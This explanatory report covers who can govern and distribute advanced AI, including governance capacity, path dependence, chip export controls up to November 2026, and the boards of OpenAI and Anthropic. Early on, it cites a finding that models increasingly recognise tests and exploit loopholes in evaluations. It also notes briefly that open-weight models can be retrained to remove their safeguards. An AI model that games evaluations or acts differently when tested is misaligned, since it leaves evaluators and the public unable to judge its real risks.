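# Who can govern and distribute advanced AI, and whether institutions can adapt in time

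## What it takes to govern AI, and why institutions become hard to change

AI governance covers the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people develop, release and use AI. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, defines the field broadly enough to include systems that nobody has built yet. Much of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models in this category change quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025, and both companies have since released much stronger models.

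Developers train an advanced AI model by using specialised chips to adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough processing power, usually called compute, can run the model. Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it for users.

A government or a company can grant or refuse access to advanced AI at three points: chips, weights and remote use. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, so a supplier that declines to sell them, or a state that forbids the sale, can stop a project before it starts. A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers or release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that other people can also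 retrain it to get round its safeguards. Most users of a closed model send requests to machines that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the operator can close an account and later reopen it.

Remote access is therefore the easiest of these decisions to reverse, and publishing a model's weights is the hardest. Publication can also make refusing remote access less effective. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a company that refuses someone access to its best model may delay them by only some months, unless they also lack the compute to run a substitute.

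### The parts of governance capacity

A body that can switch off an AI model may still judge poorly when to do so. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law article mainly about environmental and safety regulation, divides the task of governing risky technologies into knowledge and control. Knowledge means understanding what the risks are and what causes them. Control means being able to act on that understanding, which takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. For AI, we can group these elements into four parts of governance capacity: knowledge of the models, legal authority, enforcement and legitimacy.

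Developers have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, but there are gaps in what they know. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. Governments know less. According to *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026), the technical information that reaches many of them may be months or even years behind the frontier.

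Tobacco is a warning for regulators who depend on an industry for their facts. The companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, Bommasani and colleagues recount in their California report. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. Bommasani and colleagues use the case to argue for outside checks on what companies report, though they expressly decline to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI companies.

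Legal authority is the right to give a binding order, and even a powerful government can lack it. In a federal country, two levels of government may claim it. American states tried to act against tobacco more forcefully than the federal government did, but weaker federal rules overrode them. Lawyers call this preemption.

Enforcement takes staff, inspections and penalties large enough to deter violations. In 2025 twelve AI companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage risks as their models grew more capable. A company can drop these commitments unless the law requires them. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

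Legitimacy is harder to observe. It means that the people affected by a decision accept that whoever made it had the right to do so. A 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, reported by Bommasani and colleagues, found that 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. With the public this divided, any strict rule, or a refusal to make one, will disappoint many people, and the result will last only if they accept the procedure that produced it.

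Different parties may hold these capacities. A company may understand a model best, a ministry may have legal power over it, and a cloud provider may be the only party able to cut it off immediately. Four questions therefore help compare arrangements: who knew enough about the model to judge it, who could decide and whether others accepted their right to, who could enforce the decision, and how it could be revised later. Knowledge, authority and enforcement are worth much less if mistakes can't be corrected.

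### Public foundations and private ones

The American state was in a strong position on the first three questions when the internet began. In 1969 four university computers exchanged the first message over ARPANET, a Defense Department network. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) describes how the department's research agency, DARPA, then set the agenda, while federal agencies defined the protocols by which machines exchange data and publicly funded universities built the technology. Commercial firms came in large numbers only in the early 1990s, and they built on foundations that public bodies had designed.

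The order was different for frontier AI. Investors saw the commercial value of machine learning early, and a few technology firms already had the data and engineers and eventually acquired the compute. According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024. Kim concludes that governments could no longer see where the technology was heading or influence how firms built it.

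That contrast explains much about who knows and who decides, but less about how institutions revise their work, because even the internet's public designers did not manage to correct their own. They had planned its protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. Bommasani and colleagues trace the later warnings. A 1976 article listed 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and proposed measures to make systems safer. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student who wanted to count the machines on the network, released a self-copying program that he could not stop. Within a day, it compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines.

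The government prosecuted Morris under a 1986 computer-crime law but left the internet's architecture as it was. By 2002, service providers, network companies, copyright holders and a huge number of users all had a stake in that architecture, and its flaws were effectively locked in. The government had the experts, the authority and the foundations themselves, yet it missed the window, the period in which people can revise an arrangement without too much expense or disruption.

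A government also does not need to own a technology to set terms for it. When genetically modified crops reached farming in the 1990s, governments regulated them without building rival laboratories. They decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand. Kim recommends the same approach for AI. It should work best where a model needs some form of approval before it reaches the public, such as a contract with a hospital or a licence for a power grid. It should work less well for models whose weights anyone can download, because people can use them without that approval.

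### Path dependence and the urn

Social scientists call the internet's problem path dependence. Loosely, the term means only that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrower sense, in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely because the path becomes harder to leave. Economists call this increasing returns.

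A game with an urn, associated in this literature with the economist W. Brian Arthur, illustrates how institutions become hard to change. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. On each turn, a player draws a ball without looking, then returns it with another of the same colour. The first draw moves the red share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. If 50 of those 100 balls are red, it takes fifty red draws in a row to raise the red share to 67%, a change that took only one draw at the start.

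After two draws the urn holds four balls, and the chances that one, two or three of them are red are a third each. However long the game lasts, every possible number of red balls is equally likely. So a player who restarts the game a hundred times will see the share of red balls settle each time at a different, unpredictable level. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, and Arrow, in his *Foreword* to Arthur's collected papers, credits Arthur and several probability theorists with studying more complicated versions.

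Arthur argued in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small accidents do not always average out and can decide which technology wins a market. Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates Arthur's basic model with numbers. Half the buyers initially get 10 units of benefit from technique A and 8 from technique B, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Every ten adoptions of a technique add one unit to its value for everybody. At first people buy the technique they prefer, and the market shares fluctuate. But if A gets more than twenty adoptions ahead, even those who prefer B benefit more from A, and everyone chooses it from then on. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said the company launched its Java programming language "based on Arthur's ideas", according to the economist's home page, *W. Brian Arthur*.

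The urn is only an analogy for an institution. A parliament can repeal a law, but no player can take a ball out of the urn or tip it over. The analogy is useful because it shows why timing matters so much when choices are influenced by earlier ones.

### From markets to politics

Pierson finds that the causes of increasing returns Arthur listed also operate in politics. Institutions are expensive to set up, so people have reason to keep using existing ones. People learn how to work within an institution, and that knowledge is less useful elsewhere. They also coordinate around it. A licensing office, for example, becomes more useful and harder to replace as companies, insurers and courts adapt their procedures to it. And because people can lose out by backing an arrangement that others don't adopt, they support the one they expect others to support.

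Pierson adds to these a source that markets mostly lack. People who hold political authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, which gives them more authority later. A small initial advantage can grow until opponents stop contesting it openly. This mechanism doesn't depend on AI, though some writers go further and argue that AI could make institutions permanent.

Politics also has fewer of the mechanisms that help markets correct bad choices. A badly run agency seldom has a competitor waiting to take its customers. Elections are infrequent and give voters only crude control, and voters often can't tell which policy caused which result. Politicians discount the distant future. When asked in 1981 to deal with the long-term finances of the American pension system, the budget director David Stockman declined to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem".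 Those who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, because their rivals may soon be in office.

Pierson supports this with Theda Skocpol's count of mass-membership associations in the United States. Of 40 large ones founded before 1900, ten still enrolled more than 1% of the population a century or more after their founding. This is good evidence that organisations last, but it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed because they lasted.

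### How often lock-in does harm

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think harmful path dependence is rare. In 1995, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separated three situations that others had treated as one. In the first, history puts people on a path that is hard to leave but as good as any other, like parting one's hair on the left. In the second, people come to regret their path, though nobody could have known better when they chose it. In the third, they end up on a worse path although a better one was both known and within reach. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third is a real market failure, and that examples of the first two have made it seem more plausible than it should.

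In a second version of Arthur's model, technique A gives the first buyer 10 units and gains one more with every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 but gains three with every ten. Each buyer considers only their own purchase, so each picks A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 after the same number. Liebowitz and Margolis see this as a business opportunity, because a supplier who owned B could sell it below cost to the early buyers and recover the money later. If nobody finds it worthwhile to organise such a switch, it may cost more than it would bring in.

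They considerably weakened the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Its supposedly superior rival, the Dvorak layout, owed its reputation to dubious experiments, and in the ergonomic studies they cite, its advantage was 2% to 6% at most.

Those who replied to the critics accept part of this. Puffert points out that the cases which interest historians usually involve people who could not foresee the payoffs, and foresight is worst for new products in untested markets. An outcome can also be efficient overall and still matter a great deal to those who lost. Pierson's answer, which bears more directly on government, is that nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital against the benefits of a good regulator, so the profit motive that rescues technique B is weak in government. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), two of the critics, found no empirical support for harmful lock-in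 in private markets but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

The objection is therefore strong for keyboards and much weaker for institutions, but it still sets a useful standard of proof. Someone who claims that an AI rule or contract has become locked in, to everyone's detriment, should be able to name a better arrangement and explain what prevents people from adopting it. Governments do sometimes replace entrenched arrangements. Britain changed to the metric system by law, which scattered buyers and sellers could hardly have done on their own. Pierson considers this an easy case, though, because switching costs were low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move at once.

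### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if early choices weigh heavily, regulating early is difficult. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what they should change. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could readily have altered the car's design and use, but nobody could have predicted the smog or the lead in petrol.

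AI governance faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks accumulates slowly, so waiting for proof leaves people exposed. They also warn that acting early can entrench measures that do not work. This is a form of path dependence, because a premature rule acquires compliance departments, consultants and defenders, much as a technology acquires users.

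Some technologies have been regulated successfully, which would be impossible if Collingridge's argument were literally true. Parson cites estimates that American deaths from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Cars, too, were cleaned up after they came into use. Parson's explanation is that a new technology often does its damage in familiar ways, through known pollutants and known flows of energy: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Nuclear power and civil aviation lacked that advantage, since their worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes. They became safe through several layers of protection and competent operators at a limited number of sites.

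AI fits this record unevenly. Frontier training, which needs large concentrations of chips, somewhat resembles the nuclear case, but an open-weight model on thousands of private machines does not. General-purpose AI also has something of each of three kinds of risk that Parson lists among the hardest to manage: those with newly discovered causes, those that depend on how people and politicians react, and those that arise from broad and poorly defined capabilities.

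Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense, instead of trying to predict. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that people who cannot foresee the harms cannot tell how much of it to pay for either. Sometimes speed is worth more. He proposes pursuing several options while knowledge is scarce and making sure some of them are corrigible. That seems right, and it does not require complete ignorance or complete foresight. For AI, it favours, for instance, releasing a model to a limited group before publishing its weights, or writing a review date into a law. Bommasani and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the numerical thresholds that determine which models a rule covers. They argue that lawmakers should provide in advance for changing the numbers, and for replacing the measure itself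 if it stops tracking what they care about.

### The same shock under different institutions

The effect of a new event depends on existing institutions as well as on timing. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson illustrate this in *Why Nations Fail* with the Black Death, and Nagar and Eaves apply their example to AI. The fourteenth-century plague killed between 30% and 50% of Europe's people. Labour became scarce everywhere, and the surviving workers could ask for more. In eastern Europe, lords had the power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew harsher. In the west, the workers' stronger position helped break up feudalism.

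This story simplifies the history. England's parliament also capped wages, in 1351, but could not keep them under the cap. The difference between east and west therefore seems to have depended less on what the powerful wanted than on what they could enforce. This is one reason to treat enforcement separately from legal authority.

Nagar and Eaves expect AI to have a similar effect, pushing countries further apart the faster its capabilities grow and the fewer places have them. This is a forecast, and a single medieval comparison is limited evidence for it. They also give a smaller, more recent example. A 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes, realistic fake images or video of real people, when they were reported as copyright infringement but not when they were reported as a privacy violation. Only the copyright complaints were backed by a specific law. China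 had passed rules against deepfakes in 2022, though officials often applied them poorly.

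## Chips and cloud computing: who can supply or withhold them

Compute is the easiest part of advanced AI to withhold, because chips are physical goods that very few companies can make. A few firms and at least three governments can interrupt the supply at different stages, and a refusal may take effect within minutes or only after years.

### From the lithography machine to the cloud account

Production starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. It could decline an order, and the Dutch government can block one by refusing an export licence. The United States also has influence, partly because the machines contain American components. When it tightened its own export controls in December 2024, it offered exemptions to countries such as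 the Netherlands and Japan that adopted similar ones, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Withholding chipmaking machines works slowly, because factories keep the equipment they already have, and it may also fail. American controls aimed to hold China to chips of 14 to 16 nanometres (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). But in September 2023, China's Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats this as the most dramatic of several cases in which American officials underestimated workarounds to the controls.

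At the next stage, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. TSMC or Taiwan's government could turn a customer away. The United States can in effect do the same, because its rules reach foreign factories that use American technology. Under those rules, officials presume that certain advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips, and a factory serving a designer without American approval has to overcome that presumption. In November 2026 the United States left factories fewer ways to overcome it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

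Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, can refuse a buyer or make one wait longer, but it depends on TSMC to make its chips. Google depends least on Nvidia among the large buyers, because about three quarters of its compute comes from chips it designed itself, according to *Who owns the world's compute?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. But TSMC makes Google's chips too, and Google has no alternative manufacturer of comparable size.

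Cloud companies are the last link in the supply chain and can withhold computing power the fastest. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Any of these suppliers could close an account the same day it decided to, if the contract allowed it. Google also competes with Anthropic, whose models it hosts.

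A developer that lost its supplier could, in principle, find computing power elsewhere. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of them. Much of the rest was already used for other work, such as choosing which advertisements and videos people see. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would make spare capacity harder to find.

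A supplier can harm an AI developer just by refusing to sell it more chips. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer that kept all its chips but could buy no more would see its share of the world's total fall to 30% of its starting level after one year and 9% after two. Growth may be slowing, since Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that slower rate, the developer's share would still fall to 16% of its starting level after two years.

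### How concentrated the market is

Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two-thirds of the world's AI compute early that year. Epoch AI's data are consistent with the Nvidia figure but not with the compute figure.

Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60% of total processing power, according to Epoch AI, compared with 83% of spending in a single quarter. Both figures can be right. Nvidia's customers pay its profit margin on top of the cost of the hardware, whereas Google gets its own chips at roughly the price that supply partners such as Broadcom charge, so Nvidia's share of spending is larger than its share of computing. The two figures also cover different periods, since Epoch AI's includes chips accumulated over years. The lower figure is more useful for judging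 who can withhold compute, because it measures what the chips can do.

The claim that three cloud companies control two-thirds of AI computing capacity looks wrong. According to Epoch AI, those three plus Meta and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025. For the three to own two-thirds, Meta and Oracle would have to own less than 5% between them, yet Epoch AI ranks Meta among the four largest owners. "Control" might include leased chips, and Microsoft does rent some capacity from smaller clouds, but it would need to rent a great deal to close the gap. The five-company figure is safer to use. It was 63% at the start of 2024, so ownership has become more concentrated. Google alone owns about 25%.

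The 90% figure for TSMC is harder to test this way because Epoch AI sorts chips by designer and owner, not by factory. It is plausible for AI chips, though, since four of the five designers Epoch AI follows (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) rely on TSMC. The fifth, Huawei, depends mainly on Chinese factories.

All these estimates have gaps. Epoch AI works from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press, and its Chinese totals leave out smuggled chips.

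### Washington's attempts to decide who gets chips

In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called this a landmark in relations between the two countries. Chinese companies could still rent the chips through cloud services. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a speech-recognition firm on an American blacklist, used Nvidia's A100 chips this way.

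The Biden administration's last attempt to control distribution was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025. It sorted the world's countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and a third group, which included China and Russia, could expect to be denied them. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models.

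The Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule gave exporters 120 days to prepare. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", the research company Kharon reported.

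Suspending the rule was quick, but replacing it took eighteen months. Morrison Foerster notes that the suspended rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, and that exporters could not be sure whether the parts that repeated older guidance still applied. This uncertainty made it hard for them to plan.

Renting computing power remained legal. BIS had held for nearly twenty years that selling it over the internet is not an export, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over such services (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), but the bill still needed Senate approval. In August a US agency was examining how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026)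 reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice. On November 6, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) still described such renting as a loophole.

### The November 2026 rule

The administration then issued a new rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and covers the chips instead of the rental service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide and includes chips that an operator bought earlier for another purpose and now wants to use for such customers.

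BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what the leading American developers use. If operators link several sites to work as one, the sites' combined capacity counts toward the limit. Training a large model normally requires such links, so a Chinese company that rented 700 chips at each of many sites to train one would usually exceed the limit.

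An American rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because American officials see a raised risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters may import chips into these countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also lets Chinese shopping and social media companies keep using rented chips for their recommendation systems. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

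BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen happen before. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of these data centres' earlier business "contestable", so courts may have to decide how far BIS's authority goes.

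Moonshot felt the effect within days, scrapping a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects that interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas computing, which has not happened yet. Even so, the forecast suggests that the United States can slow a competent developer at this point in the chain, but not stop it.

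A slowdown at Moonshot would also affect people outside China, because the company has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If it releases new models less often, governments and firms that want a substitute for American services will have to choose from older ones.

Chinese companies that lose access to overseas computing might still be able to use banned chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers in China containing banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot disputes the documents.

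As of December 3, 2026, according to The Washington Sun, lawmakers were considering stricter limits on AI chip exports in the annual defence bill and wanted President Trump's approval before going ahead. A statute would be harder to undo than the rules of the past two years, because only Congress can repeal a law, whereas BIS could abandon the Diffusion Rule with an announcement. That would give chip buyers more certainty, but it would also make a badly drafted limit last longer, and a limit based on a fixed number of processing units will quickly become outdated as chips improve.

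### What countries without a frontier developer can do

South-East Asia shows how exposed a country can be when it hosts data centres but makes none of the chips. The November rule on chip exports could end the region's data-centre boom, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Singapore's first response was to study the details. The American government can revise the rule quickly, but a developer in Malaysia can't easily find another use for a half-finished data centre.

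Europe is trying to own more of the supply. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in November 2026 that seven AI "gigafactories", large publicly backed computing centres, would cost about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. She put the cost of Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so the gigafactories would cost a few per cent of one year's spending. They could give European researchers and start-ups a place to train models without renting from an American company, but they won't bring Europe level with the five largest owners.

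Other governments buy public compute on a smaller scale, mainly for researchers who could not afford commercial prices. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The University of Bristol runs the machine and the British government allocates most access to it, but Nvidia supplies replacement chips and software updates.

In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty, Tran (2026) observes that governments point to domestic models, public compute and locally hosted clouds as proof of independence. Writers use "sovereignty" to mean several things, including the legal authority of the state, the autonomy of national industry and people's control over their own data. A list of assets doesn't show whether a country has any of these. Tran asks instead who can revise a decision once circumstances or public purposes change.

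The review breaks this ability into two parts. "Authoritative corrigibility" means that evidence of a mistake can reach a body with the power to order a correction. It adds to Collingridge's idea of a corrigible decision the requirement that someone has the authority to correct it. "Retained option value" means that a workable alternative still exists technically, under the contract and within the organisation. A ministry may have one without the other. For example, its auditors may prove that a cloud service is failing, and its minister may order a change that nobody can carry out without interrupting hospital appointments or benefit payments.

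Switching cloud providers takes a lot of work. Engineers have to rewrite applications for the new provider's interface, move large amounts of data, replace the systems that check users' identities and monitor the service, and rebuild any models they had adapted. Staff then have to learn the new system. A country keeps full legal authority over the service, but it may never use that authority because switching is so difficult.

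Owning compute therefore brings less independence than it seems to, and renting can bring more. A state-owned data centre whose software runs only on one company's chips can't easily switch suppliers. A government that rents from two providers, keeps copies of its data and uses an open-weight model that runs on either can leave one of them in weeks. Anthropic has a similar arrangement on a much larger scale, since it rents from two cloud companies that each design their own chips. This suggests that money alone isn't enough for the gigafactories, and that they should also be judged on whether their managers could switch to another chip designer and who would have the power to tell them to.

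Tran's framework is more useful for asking such questions than for answering them. The published indicators in the review record resources and policies but hardly measure whether anyone could leave an arrangement, so they can't show which countries still have alternatives. The review also cites the political scientist Daniel Mügge, who found that EU debates about AI sovereignty have mostly stressed legal independence and competitiveness, and given less weight to what citizens can control. Replacing an American cloud company with a European one would not necessarily give the public more say.

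African governments mostly prioritise economic development when they discuss AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches and statements by ten governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries. All thirteen strategies heavily emphasised economic development, and the paper rates six of them low on safety. Most of the documents hardly discuss dependence on foreign technology or the concentration of power. Kenya's strategy is a partial exception because it identifies platform power and "data colonialism" as problems.

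A shortage of money and electricity explains much of this, and it is a sensible reason to want useful AI soon. Iluobe and Selvan reply that dependence is already building up, so a country that waits until it is richer may find it costly to change suppliers. Their evidence covers government announcements, which may differ from what procurement offices do. A poorer country that can't build a rival to TSMC has the most room to act in procurement, where it can refuse contracts that give it no way to take its data and leave.

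### Few suppliers: easier to watch, harder to escape

A concentrated supply makes rules easier to enforce. To track where advanced chips go, officials can start with a few designers and one main manufacturer. The November rule would be almost unenforceable if hundreds of firms made such chips. Some writers value chip tracking because it helps keep open the option of restraining AI later.

Even so, officials lose track of some chips. The reported servers in China would have been covered by an export ban, and American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. The November rule depends on what a supplier knows about the final customer, including who owns the customer's parent company. Its exception for recommendation systems is another problem, because chips that rank videos can also train other models, and an inspector counting hardware would not see which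 they were being used for.

Concentration in the supply chain makes many countries dependent on the United States, even when they are not the target of its controls. The supply chain that lets the United States slow Moonshot also lets it decide how fast Malaysia or Brazil may build data centres. Their governments had no vote on the rule and could formally comment only after it was in force. This weakens the legitimacy of a control whose enforcement depends partly on their help.

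Dependence also gives buyers a reason to pay for alternatives they would otherwise consider too expensive. China has done so with Huawei's chips, and each Chinese company that writes its software for them makes them more useful to the next, an example of the increasing returns Arthur described. The United States may therefore weaken its control over chips by using it often. Broad restrictions on third countries carry the most risk because they also create customers outside China for a potential rival to Nvidia. A narrower control with published licence criteria and a fixed review date would keep most of the tracking advantage and give those countries less reason to look for another supplier.

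## Who controls the AI companies: OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic's trust and ordinary ownership

An AI developer's managers decide what it trains and when it releases a model, though chip makers and cloud companies can stop supplying the developer. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to companies that work this way. OpenAI and Anthropic instead each let a separate body, with a duty to the company's mission, choose all or most of the directors.

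### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. In May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can hold charities to their purposes.

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The Decoder reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion and that Microsoft held 27% of the company. OpenAI was then valued at about $500 billion, so the foundation owned roughly 26%. The foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint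 its directors.

That right was one of the conditions that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set before she agreed not to oppose the deal, according to Delaware News (2025). Accounts differ on who can dismiss directors, which matters because directors have a reason to please investors who could remove them. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, only the foundation can dismiss them. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan, calls the power "non-exclusive", meaning that somebody else has it too. Delaware's wording fits the coalition's reading better, since it applies "sole" to appointments.

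The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can require changes to a model or halt its release. The company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. No other leading developer has published such an explicit power to stop a release.

The foundation and the company are separate legal bodies, but their boards overlap. When the restructuring closed, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. California's attorney general required a majority of independent directors, but according to the condition quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the company's own board determines who is independent.

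Microsoft's influence over OpenAI comes mainly through contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 terms, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI's systems were verified to have reached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most valuable work), whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud supplier, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

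Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control held by OpenAI's foundation was "illusory", because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values. The nonprofit's directors had made one serious attempt to overrule the company's chief executive, in 2023.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They clearly had the authority to do so, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no vote on the board.

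The directors could not keep Altman out. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Late on November 21, the company announced an agreement for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

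The directors had formal authority but could not enforce their decisions once the staff could move to a company with enough compute to employ them. They also lacked legitimacy, because they had explained themselves so briefly that employees could not judge whether they were right.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A board that published a specific warning about a model might keep more of its staff, but it would still need enough of them to stay.

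### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how a special share, Class T, lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so investors and the public have no say in who serves.

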